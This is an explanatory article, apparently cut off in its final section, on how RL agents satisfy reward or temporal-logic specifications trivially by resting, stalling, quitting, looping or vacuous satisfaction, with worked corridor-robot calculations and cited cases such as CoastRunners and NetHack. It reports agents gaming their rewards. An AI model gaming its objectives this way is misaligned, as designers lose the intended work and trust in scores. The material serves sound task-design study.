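# Trivial solutions to reward and recurrence specifications in reinforcement learning, and how to design tasks that exclude them

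## What counts as satisfying a specification trivially?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to score well on a task. The designer writes a formal statement of the task, called the specification, which is usually a rule for assigning numerical rewards. Some specifications have a trivial solution, meaning that the agent can satisfy them fully without doing any of the work the designer intended.

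Peter Whidden ran into a similar problem when he trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning. Whidden wanted the agent to explore the game's map, so his program stored shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent soon left its starting room but then stayed in one corner of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing screens that counted as new. It could therefore collect reward without going anywhere. As Whidden put it, "our objective was better satisfied by watching the flowers and waves" than by travelling. When he raised the threshold for what counted as a new screen, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

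### Agents, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the action's immediate consequence. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of starting in each state, the reward function and a discount factor.

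The agent is not after the largest next reward. Its objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, is a high long-term return, and the return is the sum of rewards over time:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now adds 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, to the return. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Only expected return counts, so two policies with the same expected return are equally good solutions, even if one delivers parcels and the other stands still.

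### Requirements over time

A designer can also state a task as a logical requirement on behaviour. The usual language is linear temporal logic, which the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces to Pnueli's 1977 work. Its formulas are built from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". The robot's behaviour produces an endless sequence of changes in which statements are true. A formula divides all possible sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

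Two operators do most of the work. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". With ¬ for "not", they give four basic patterns:

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬p | p never happens | The robot never drives onto the epoxy floor |
| Reachability | F p | p happens at least once | The robot visits the break room at some point |
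| Recurrence | GF p | p happens again and again, for ever | The robot keeps coming back to check the kitchen |
| Persistence | FG p | from some moment on, p holds for good | The robot reaches its charger and remains there |

Names for these formulas vary. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes GF formulas as suited to periodic surveillance and FG formulas to stability, while Manganaris and colleagues follow an older classification in which F p is a "guarantee".

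GF p means that however long the robot has been running, p will hold at some later moment. FG p means that from some moment on, p always holds. Any behaviour that satisfies FG p therefore satisfies GF p, but a robot that checks the kitchen every hour and leaves again satisfies only GF p, the recurrence formula.

None of these formulas sets a time limit. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) describes a simulated agent that had to walk perpetually between an office and a coffee room, but was penalized more for moving than for staying put. The resulting policy did nothing with high probability and, very occasionally, took a random action. These random actions eventually take the agent round the loop, so the policy satisfies the requirement, but a single loop takes exponentially long. A stricter version of the task ruled out this waiting by allowing five steps for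 each leg of the trip.

Designers often want the agent to react to events, so they use a response specification, G(request → F grant), which requires that every request is eventually followed by a grant. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) points out that any run without a request also satisfies this formula, which is an instance of vacuous satisfaction.

### Trivial and null policies

A policy is trivial if it fully satisfies or maximises the specification while doing none of the intended work. Let W(π) be the amount of intended work that a policy π does, such as the number of parcels it delivers or rooms it inspects. Under a reward function, π is trivial if W(π) = 0 and no policy has a higher expected return. Under a logical requirement, π is trivial if W(π) = 0 and π is certain to satisfy the formula.

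The simplest candidate for a trivial policy is the null policy, which always takes the do-nothing action or ends the task at once. Almost every task that lets the agent wait or quit has one, but it is usually harmless because it scores badly. It is trivial only when it counts as a full solution under the specification.

Other trivial policies take a few steps before staying put. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play in 2018 using a learned reward function. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key. The learned function rewarded the agent for being in promising positions, such as the top of the ladder, as well as for real progress. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and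 stayed there indefinitely.

The quantity W is not in the specification. It is what the designer has in mind, and it cannot be derived from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any environment and any policy, some reward function makes that policy optimal. One way to build such a function is to subtract a point whenever the agent takes an action that the policy never takes. If the policy is deterministic, it is then the only optimal one. So some reward function makes standing still forever the only optimal policy, and nothing in the formalism distinguishes that function from a sensible one.

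A small slip can make a formula fail to express what was intended. Tumova and colleagues want their example robot to avoid the epoxy floor, which calls for G ¬epoxy, but the formula they print has ¬G epoxy. This only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at least once, so a robot that drives on it all day and leaves once still satisfies the formula.

### Easy tasks, elaborate exploits and stuck learners

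A simple solution is not necessarily a problem, because triviality depends on intent. Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to remain in its dock overnight and writes a formula requiring this. The null policy satisfies the formula and does everything the hospital wanted, so the task is merely easy. If the hospital had written the same formula hoping that the robot would patrol the corridors and return to the dock between rounds, the null policy would be a trivial solution. An observer who could see the formula and the robot, but did not know the hospital's plans, could not tell the two cases apart.

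Trivial policies are a kind of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their lead example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They observe that a designer can easily leave out a criterion for success, which makes the specification easier to satisfy with a "degenerate solution".

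Much specification gaming is difficult, though. The best-known case is probably the boat in a racing game that circles a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the course. Dharna and colleagues describe Bird and Layzell's 2002 attempt to evolve an electronic oscillator, which instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and used them as its output. They also describe an agent trained to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon game *NetHack*. It achieved a 40% success rate without leaving the first level, by searching for a yellow mold and eating it. This causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance at every step. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it.

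Earlier algorithms had not found the *NetHack* exploit, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored better. Krakovna and colleagues note more generally that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would not. Finding a null policy takes no such skill. An agent can come across one in the first minutes of training, and a designer can write one down before training starts, whereas designers usually learn of elaborate exploits only after an agent has found them.

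An agent can also do nothing useful even though its reward favours the real task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example from a small grid game in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The agent earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three internal "needs" that grew over time. In some runs it also had a button that reset all three needs at once. Agents learned the game in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

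Metoyer's calculations show that playing the game could earn more reward than just pressing the button, so a higher return from pressing does not explain why the agents failed to learn the game. The reward for relief at each step is the drop in a quantity called the drive, the sum of the squared needs. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. All three needs start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and no agent can collect more than 0.75 from relief however often it presses (the same cap holds for any discount factor). Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the game and found a route to the goal with a return above 0.75 on every one. The best routes used the button once or twice and still finished the game. This calculation assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7×7 patch, but agents with the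 same limited view had learned the game when the button was absent. The failed agents had learned almost nothing and still chose actions nearly at random. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents learned the game in every run.

The agents in *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) traded the output of a solar plant and drifted towards making no trades. Their reward included a large term that depended on prices and the plant's output but not on the agent's actions. This term added the same amount to every policy's return, so it could not make inaction optimal, but it did swamp the small gains from good trades. The researchers responded by measuring reward relative to a no-trade baseline, so that doing nothing earned zero.

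A stuck learner and a trivial policy need different fixes. The solar traders were stuck and needed a clearer signal of a gain that was already available. When a trivial policy is optimal, a better learning algorithm only finds it more reliably, so the designer has to change the specification.

Behaviour alone often does not show which of the two has occurred. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), walking robots trained from scratch with a basic reward for following speed commands tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling, and never crossed them. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a simulated inspection agent kept turning on the spot until its time ran out, because it received reward for facing its target even while stationary. The researchers identified this incentive, but to show that turning is a trivial policy, they would also have to show that no policy earns more,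 including those that complete the inspection.

### A robot in a corridor

Most of these environments are too large for anyone to work out by hand which policy is best. A much smaller one will do for the purpose. It is a corridor of five cells in a row, with a shelf at each end and a charging dock in the middle:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf A | | Dock D | | Shelf B |

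At each step, a robot moves one cell left or right or stays where it is. Its intended work is to carry parcels from shelf A to shelf B, so W is the number of parcels that arrive at B. A trip from A to B takes four moves and passes through the dock, and going back for the next parcel takes another four. The null policy is to stay put at every step.

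## When does resting, looping or quitting earn the highest return?

A trivial policy is optimal when no policy that does the work earns a higher return. Suppose the robot in the corridor has just picked up a parcel at shelf A, four moves from shelf B, and let γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 on each of the four moves adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 to the return. The delivery happens on the fourth move, so its reward is multiplied by 0.729.

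### Resting

Designers often penalize a robot for moving, perhaps to save its battery. Suppose each move earns a reward of −1, staying put earns 0, and the reward function has no other terms. No policy can have a return above zero, and the null policy, which always stays put, has a return of zero, so it is optimal. The same is true in any task where no reward is positive and the agent can always rest for a reward of zero.

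A bonus R for each delivery changes this only if it is large enough. The trip from A to B returns 0.729R − 3.439, which beats resting when

R > 3.439/0.729 ≈ 4.72.

For a trip of n moves that cost c each, the condition is

R > c(1 − γⁿ) / ((1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹).

The threshold grows faster than the distance, because a longer trip incurs more penalties and delays the bonus. A robot that starts at the dock must fetch the parcel first, so its trip takes six moves and the threshold rises to 7.94. After a delivery, the next one is eight moves away, and the threshold is 11.91. With a bonus of 6, a robot that starts at A with a parcel delivers it and then rests at B forever, while a robot that starts at the dock never leaves. A designer who tested only the robot starting at A would see a delivery and might think the bonus was adequate.

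Uncertain delivery raises the threshold further. If the parcel arrives with probability p and the robot is penalized for all four moves either way, the expected return is 0.729pR − 3.439, so the bonus must exceed 4.72/p. This threshold is 5.90 when p = 0.8, 9.43 when p = 0.5 and 47.2 when p = 0.1. If a failed delivery also brings a penalty K on the last move, the condition becomes pR − (1 − p)K > 4.72. With p = 0.8 and K = 10, the bonus must exceed 8.40. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that loses points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

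Whether resting is optimal depends on what determines p. If half of all deliveries fail because something blocks shelf B and the robot can't do anything about it, resting is optimal at a bonus of 6. If they fail because the robot has not yet learned to steer, resting earns more than its current attempts, but a better-trained robot would earn more by working.

### Stalling

Some reward functions pay the agent for every step it keeps going, for example for every step a walking robot stays upright. Suppose the corridor robot earns 1 on every step, whatever it does, and a delivery earns an extra R but ends the episode. A robot that never delivers collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One that delivers on step k collects 1 on each of the first k steps, plus the bonus, and gives up everything after that. Its return is

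10 + γᵏ⁻¹(R − 9).

The 9 is γ/(1 − γ), which is the value, at the moment of delivery, of all the later steps the robot gives up by delivering. If R is above 9, the robot should deliver as soon as it can. If R is below 9, every delay raises the return, so the best policy is never to deliver. This threshold doesn't depend on the distance to shelf B, so a robot holding the parcel next to the shelf has the same reason to wait as one at the other end of the corridor.

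The discount factor has opposite effects on resting and stalling. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the bonus needed to get the robot moving, from 4.72 to 4.06, because the bonus is discounted less by the time the robot reaches it. It also increases the bonus needed to make the robot finish, from 9 to 99, because finishing now gives up much more discounted future reward. Raising γ to stop an agent from resting can therefore make it stall.

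Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. The designer adds a reward for balancing. The balancing rewards may add up to more than the reward for arriving, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

The agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* would also have stopped receiving reward if it had finished. If the top rung gave a reward of u per step, finishing was worthwhile only if it gave more than uγ/(1 − γ) in addition to u. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains why a learned reward function would reward reaching the rung at all. People who compare clips of play tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position. If the learning method assumes that they judge only what happened within the clip, it treats the expected later reward as a reward for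 the position itself.

The paper uses a three-state example to show how little of this confusion is needed. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success leads to a halfway state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then back to the common state. The objective is the undiscounted average reward per step.

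With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that keeps going round spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the goal, and averages 99/102 ≈ 0.97 per step. If the learned reward function assigns the halfway state a reward u instead of −1, staying there earns u per step, while going round averages (100 + u)/102. Staying earns more when u exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. Giving the halfway state 1% of the goal's reward is therefore enough to keep the agent there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

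The paper's first theorem shows that this holds generally in the three-state example. If the learned function mixes reward even slightly with the value of what comes later, the agent gets the worst possible average when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The paper attributes this to two features of the environment: the agent cannot visit the highly rewarded states often, and it can visit valuable but poorly rewarded states as often as it likes. *Montezuma's Revenge* has the first feature in an extreme form, since the agent can finish the level only once. The paper uses the game as an illustration, and the theorem does not cover it.

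A more recent agent learned almost never to stop. *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (Singh and Singh, 2026) trained an agent to improve the boxes that an object detector draws around things in photographs. The agent could adjust a box up to 15 times and could stop at any point. In one version of the reward, the agent received the overlap between its box and the correct one, measured from 0 to 1, at every step, and ten times the overlap for stopping. This version also penalized the agent when the box departed from a prediction that it would keep moving at constant velocity. By the 26th of 70 rounds of training, the probability of stopping had fallen below 0.01, and it never recovered. The standard accuracy score for the boxes was 0.035, compared with 0.490 for the detector alone.

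Singh and Singh explain the collapse by adding up the rewards. At the start of training, each step earned about 0.42, or 6.3 over 15 steps, whereas the bonus for stopping was at most 6.0 for a typical final box. This margin is narrow, though they call it large. The comparison is clearer at equal overlap. If the box stays where it is, the bonus for stopping is ten times the reward for one more step, so continuing earns more whenever more than ten steps remain (ignoring discounting), as is the case at the start of a 15-step episode.

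The reward function therefore gave the agent an incentive to stall, which explains why it gave up stopping, but it does not explain why the agent made the boxes less accurate. The average overlap fell from 0.42 to 0.21, which halved the reward per step. The agent could have kept the original overlap, without incurring any motion penalties, by leaving the box alone. The average reward per episode also stayed near zero throughout training, far below 6.3.

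In the version that worked, the agent earned reward for the *change* in overlap at each step and lost 0.05 per step. The changes add up to the final overlap minus the initial one, so extra steps without improvement only lower the return. The probability of stopping rose from 0.50 to 0.69 during training. Singh and Singh credit a new penalty on jerky movements, which replaced the constant-velocity one. But this version also lacked the per-step reward for overlap itself and had half the stopping bonus, so the comparison cannot show which change made this version work.

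### Quitting

A designer who wants to discourage stalling may charge for time. Suppose every step costs 1, whether or not the robot moves, and a delivery ends the episode with no bonus. Waiting for ever now returns −10, and delivering from A returns −3.439, so the robot has a reason to hurry. But suppose there is also a stairwell one move from shelf A, and driving into it ends the episode with a penalty P. This returns −1 − P, which is better than delivering whenever

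P < 3.439 − 1 ≈ 2.44.

With a penalty of 2, the best policy is to throw the robot and its parcel down the stairs. More generally, if the exit is m moves away, the delivery is n moves away and each step costs c, quitting wins when

P < cγ(1 − γⁿ⁻ᵐ)/(1 − γ).

The longer the work takes, the larger the penalty has to be, but with γ = 0.9 and c = 1 the right-hand side never exceeds 9. A penalty of 9 or more therefore makes the stairwell unattractive however long the work takes.

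A delivery bonus R can replace some or all of the penalty P. Delivering earns more than the stairwell when 0.729R + P > 2.44, so a bonus of 3.35 is enough without a penalty. If the robot sometimes falls by accident, a large penalty, unlike a bonus, also lowers the expected return from trying to deliver. If resting loses little reward, the penalty can then make the robot do nothing instead of quitting.

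### Going round in circles

Rewards for finishing a task can be so rare that an agent hardly ever finds one by trial and error. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose the corridor robot earns 1 for each move towards B while it carries a parcel, and nothing for moving away or standing still. Moves again carry no penalty, and a delivery earns R and ends the episode.

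Now consider the robot in cell 4, one move from the shelf. If it delivers, it collects 1 + R. If it steps back to cell 3 and forward to cell 4 for ever, it collects 0, then 1, then 0, then 1, and its return is

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74.

The robot will never deliver unless the bonus exceeds 3.74. With γ = 0.99, the bonus would have to exceed 48.7. In general, if one round of a loop takes L steps and earns discounted reward C, repeating it forever returns C/(1 − γᴸ). When C is positive, this return grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

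Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. According to their account, as cited in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each circle earned a net reward, all of it from the half that took the bicycle closer to the goal. In later retellings, including the one in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the bicycle often circles the goal instead.

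Klassen reduces the case to a row of states with no discounting. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so each round trip gains 1. With enough round trips, the agent can collect more than the reward for the goal, however large that reward is.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar example from football, in which a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate rapidly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that such a reward fails because the agent can alternate between touching and not touching the ball without trying to win the game.

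The best-known example of looping is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent was trained on the game *CoastRunners*, which gives players points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. According to OpenAI, this was also more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Completing the course normally is therefore not the best policy under this score, although circling may not be the best one either.

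### Progress rewards that cannot be farmed

The designer of the bicycle task could have charged the agent for driving away from the goal as much as it earned for driving towards it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one for states closer to the goal. On a step from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

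γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this creates no profitable loop, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})].

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent runs forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the first term is zero as long as the final state has zero potential. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best.

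In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of moves left to shelf B, so Φ is −4 at A and 0 at B. The four moves of a delivery then earn extra rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. For a robot that starts at A with a parcel, the table compares the extra return from this scheme with that from the earlier bonus of 1 per forward move.

| Behaviour | Extra return, +1 per forward move | Extra return, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
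|---|---|---|
| Deliver in four moves | 3.44 | 4.00 |
| Stay at A for ever | 0 | 4.00 |
| Go to cell 4, then shuttle between cells 3 and 4 for ever | 6.16 | 4.00 |

In the middle row, a robot that stands still at A earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 on every step. Over an infinite future this comes to 0.4/0.1 = 4, exactly what the delivering robot collects in four moves. A single loop can also earn a small positive reward when potentials are negative and γ is below 1, but never more than the agent would have collected by going elsewhere.

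The guarantee also applies when the optimal policy is a bad one. If each move gives a reward of −1 and the delivery bonus is only 3, resting at A is the best policy both before and after shaping. Shaping can help an agent find a good policy that is already optimal under the original reward, but it does not remove a task's trivial solution.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works, only potential-based bonuses and rescaling the whole reward function are guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that task.

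Final states need a potential of zero because shaping subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves it, and an episode ends before the agent can leave a final state. If the designer gave the stairwell a potential of 5, the robot would earn an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for driving into it and would never lose that reward on a later step, so the shaping would reward quitting.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested these points on agents that had to reach a goal across a small grid, through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. Touching the lava ended the episode with no reward. In one condition the potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. In another, the agents earned a bonus whenever that potential rose and lost nothing when it fell, much as the bicycle agent had.

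None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned to reach the goal. When they always took their preferred action, they looped in almost every episode. Agents given the same distance measure in potential-based form averaged a success rate of 97% on the wall task and 61% on the lava task by the end of training.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, which takes six actions including the turns, could return about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0. They conclude that the optimal policy *can* change, but their figures support a stronger conclusion. An agent next to the goal and facing it collects at most 1 for the task and 0.118 for the last step if it finishes. If it turns round and shuttles instead, with most of the episode remaining, it collects about 1.9, less a few per cent because of the 324-step limit. Looping therefore earned more than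 finishing under this reward, so these agents were not simply failing to learn.

Potential-based shaping also gave agents an immediate extra reward for stepping into the lava, because final states have a potential of zero and all other states had negative potentials. Halfway to the goal, this reward was about 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. The extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the better policy. But agents have not learned this at the start of training. In the first 500,000 training steps, agents that saw a 7×7 patch of the grid ended 53% of lava-task episodes in lava with straight-line shaping, compared with 23% without shaping.

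### Optimal policy or stuck learner?

An agent that loops or quits may have found the best policy under its reward function, or it may have missed a better one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a classroom exercise in which a single reward produces either case. The agent starts in one corner of a 5×5 grid and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1. Two pits, each four steps from the start, also end the episode. Entering a pit normally gives a reward of −10, but students can change this value.

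When students change the pit reward to +5, the agent goes to a pit. It did so in all ten of Jueng's training runs, and it is natural to conclude that the new reward has made falling into pits the best policy. With γ = 0.95, however, the two routes return

- goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38
- pit: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00

The goal is still clearly better. The agent missed it because the pits are closer and end the episode, so it kept falling into one before finding the goal.

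With a pit reward of +20, the pit returns 16.86 and the goal still returns 6.38. The agent again went to a pit in all ten runs, but this time the pit was the higher-return choice. The two routes return the same amount at a pit reward of 7.774, and above that the pit returns more. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as a fault in the reward.

Jueng found the best possible return by value iteration. This method starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing. That is quick for 25 cells but impossible for most robots. Even without value iteration, one can show that a trivial policy is not optimal by finding a single policy with a higher return, such as a hand-written script or a human demonstration. Showing that it is optimal requires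 ruling out every alternative.

The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* kept turning on the spot until its time ran out, but the shortcut shows that this earned less than getting the target into view. A robot facing its target earned up to 0.2 per step and paid a step cost of 0.05. After 100 steps the episode ended with a penalty of 10, so staying put earned at most 99 × 0.15 − 10 = 4.85, ignoring discounting. A robot that got the target into view earned 10, plus 2.5 for every metre of progress towards the best viewpoint. The shortest route to a view of the target averaged 2.1 metres, so a success was worth about 15, ignoring the small step costs and any rewards or penalties for heading along the way. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a success after ten steps still earned about 14, compared with at most about 5.8 for staying put.

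Turning on the spot was therefore not a trivial policy in the strict sense, because a successful inspection earned a higher return. But an untrained robot also crashes, and a collision ended the episode with a penalty of 10. If the robot succeeds with probability p and crashes otherwise, an attempt is worth about 15p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds the 4.85 from turning on the spot only when p is above roughly 0.59. Until the robot can succeed that often, it earns a higher return by turning on the spot, which gives it no practice at inspection.

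The researchers added a penalty of 0.5 per step for staying near the same spot for more than three steps, which changed the net reward per step from 0.15 to -0.35. The final trained robot succeeded in 81% of test episodes, with any collision counted as a failure. Even under the original reward, a robot with that success rate would have earned about 10 per episode, twice the most it could earn by standing still. The penalty helped the robot get past a bad stage of learning and did not need to change which policy was best.

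A theorem can sometimes show that looping is not the best policy, without a calculation of returns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on the shortest route around obstacles. On the wall task, with agents that saw only a 5×5 patch, 3 of 10 runs ended in loops and never learned. Looping could not have been the best policy, because potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies almost unchanged even with the time limit. The other seven runs reached the goal in at least 94% of final tests, which confirmed this.

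One possible cause of the failures was the small reward for standing still that comes with negative potentials. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), even though reaching the goal gave a higher discounted return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised the potential of every non-final state by 1, so that standing still earned a small penalty instead. Two of ten new runs still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

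## When does a trivial policy satisfy a recurrence specification?

Suppose the designer of the corridor robot replaces the reward function with the formula GF D, which requires the robot to be at the charging dock infinitely often. The designer chooses this formula because a robot that carries parcels between the shelves passes the dock on every trip. But a robot that drives to the dock and parks there also satisfies it, because it is at the dock at every later moment, and it delivers nothing. With a reward function, the designer could have raised the delivery bonus until delivering parcels gave a higher return than staying parked. The formula has no bonus to raise, since a policy either satisfies it or does not.

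### Resting solutions

Parking works for any condition p if the agent is certain to reach a state where p holds and can then stay there forever. Such a policy, a resting solution, satisfies the persistence formula FG p and therefore also GF p. Several recurrence requirements GF p₁, GF p₂, … share a resting solution if all their conditions hold in one such state. If the designer also requires the battery to be full again and again, the parked robot still satisfies the specification, because the dock keeps its battery full. Requiring GF A ∧ GF B (where ∧ means "and") excludes resting, because no cell contains both shelves.

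It still allows some trivial policies, such as shuttling between the shelves without carrying anything. Even random movement works, because a robot that moves left or right at random visits each of the five cells infinitely often with probability 1. The same is true of random movement in any finite environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Random movement therefore satisfies every combination of recurrence requirements about places in the corridor, and the designer has to add a requirement about the parcels to exclude it.

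Some tasks require the agent to go back and forth. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) trained an agent on a 5×5 grid to keep returning to regions A and B while avoiding region C (GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬C). An action aimed at the upper right moved the agent right with probability 0.4, up with probability 0.4 and nowhere with probability 0.2, except in the upper right corner, where the agent always stayed put. The other three diagonal actions worked the same way, so the agent could be certain of staying still only in a corner. Staying still could therefore have satisfied the specification only if a corner belonged to both A and B. Random wandering would also have failed, because it would eventually have entered C.

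When episodes end, GF p no longer requires p to recur. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* uses a temporal logic for finite runs, in which G and F range only over the remaining steps. In this logic, GF p is true exactly when p holds at the last step, because F p can be true there only if p is, and p holding there makes F p true at every earlier step. A robot could idle for most of a 200-step episode and satisfy GF D by reaching the dock in time for the final step. GF A ∧ GF B, which excluded resting on endless runs, becomes impossible to satisfy because the robot cannot finish at both shelves. For finite episodes, the designer needs a different specification, such as a visit to A, then to B, then to A again.

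### Vacuous satisfaction

Response specifications also have trivial solutions. A system that grants at every step, regardless of requests, satisfies G(request → F grant) because each request has a grant at the same step. It also satisfies GF grant, a stronger formula that does not mention requests.

Beer and colleagues turned this observation into a test for vacuous satisfaction, which Kupferman and Vardi later generalised. The test takes one part of the formula and replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the system still satisfies the stronger formula, the part did no work, and the system satisfies the original formula vacuously with respect to it. The response formula has two parts to try:

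| Part | Replaced with | Stronger formula | Behaviour that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | true | GF grant | Granting again and again, whether or not anyone asks |
| grant | false | G ¬request | Never letting a request arise |

The request becomes "true" because an obligation that always applies is harder to meet than one that applies only sometimes. The grant becomes "false" because, if a grant can never come, the formula is satisfied only when there are no requests.

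An agent can use the bottom row only if it has some influence over the requests. The agents in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* had that influence. One task added a clause to *Taxi*, a standard grid game in which a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. The clause required the taxi to visit a maintenance location at some point after any maintenance warning. Under all three reward schemes tested, every trained taxi completed its trip and avoided the situation that set off the warning, so none had to make the visit.

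Whether this counts as cheating depends on why the designer included the clause. If the warning indicates wear and tear, a taxi that never triggers it is doing well. If the designer wanted to know whether the taxi would respond to a warning, these runs don't show that either way. The taxis did deliver their passengers, so their policies were not trivial for the task as a whole.

### An arbiter that ignores its clients

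Vacuity is easiest to study in reactive synthesis, where a program builds a system from a formula. The environment controls the inputs, the system controls the outputs, and the system has to satisfy the formula whatever inputs arrive. If the formula requires every request to be granted, the system cannot satisfy it trivially by preventing requests, because requests are inputs. The remaining trivial policy is to issue grants whether or not requests arrive.

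Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, discuss an arbiter that gives two clients access to a shared resource. Client 1 sends requests r₁ and receives grants g₁, and client 2 likewise has r₂ and g₂. The specification has three parts:

- G(r₁ → F g₁): the arbiter eventually answers every request from client 1.
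- G(r₂ → F g₂): the arbiter eventually answers every request from client 2.
- G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂): the arbiter never grants to both at once.

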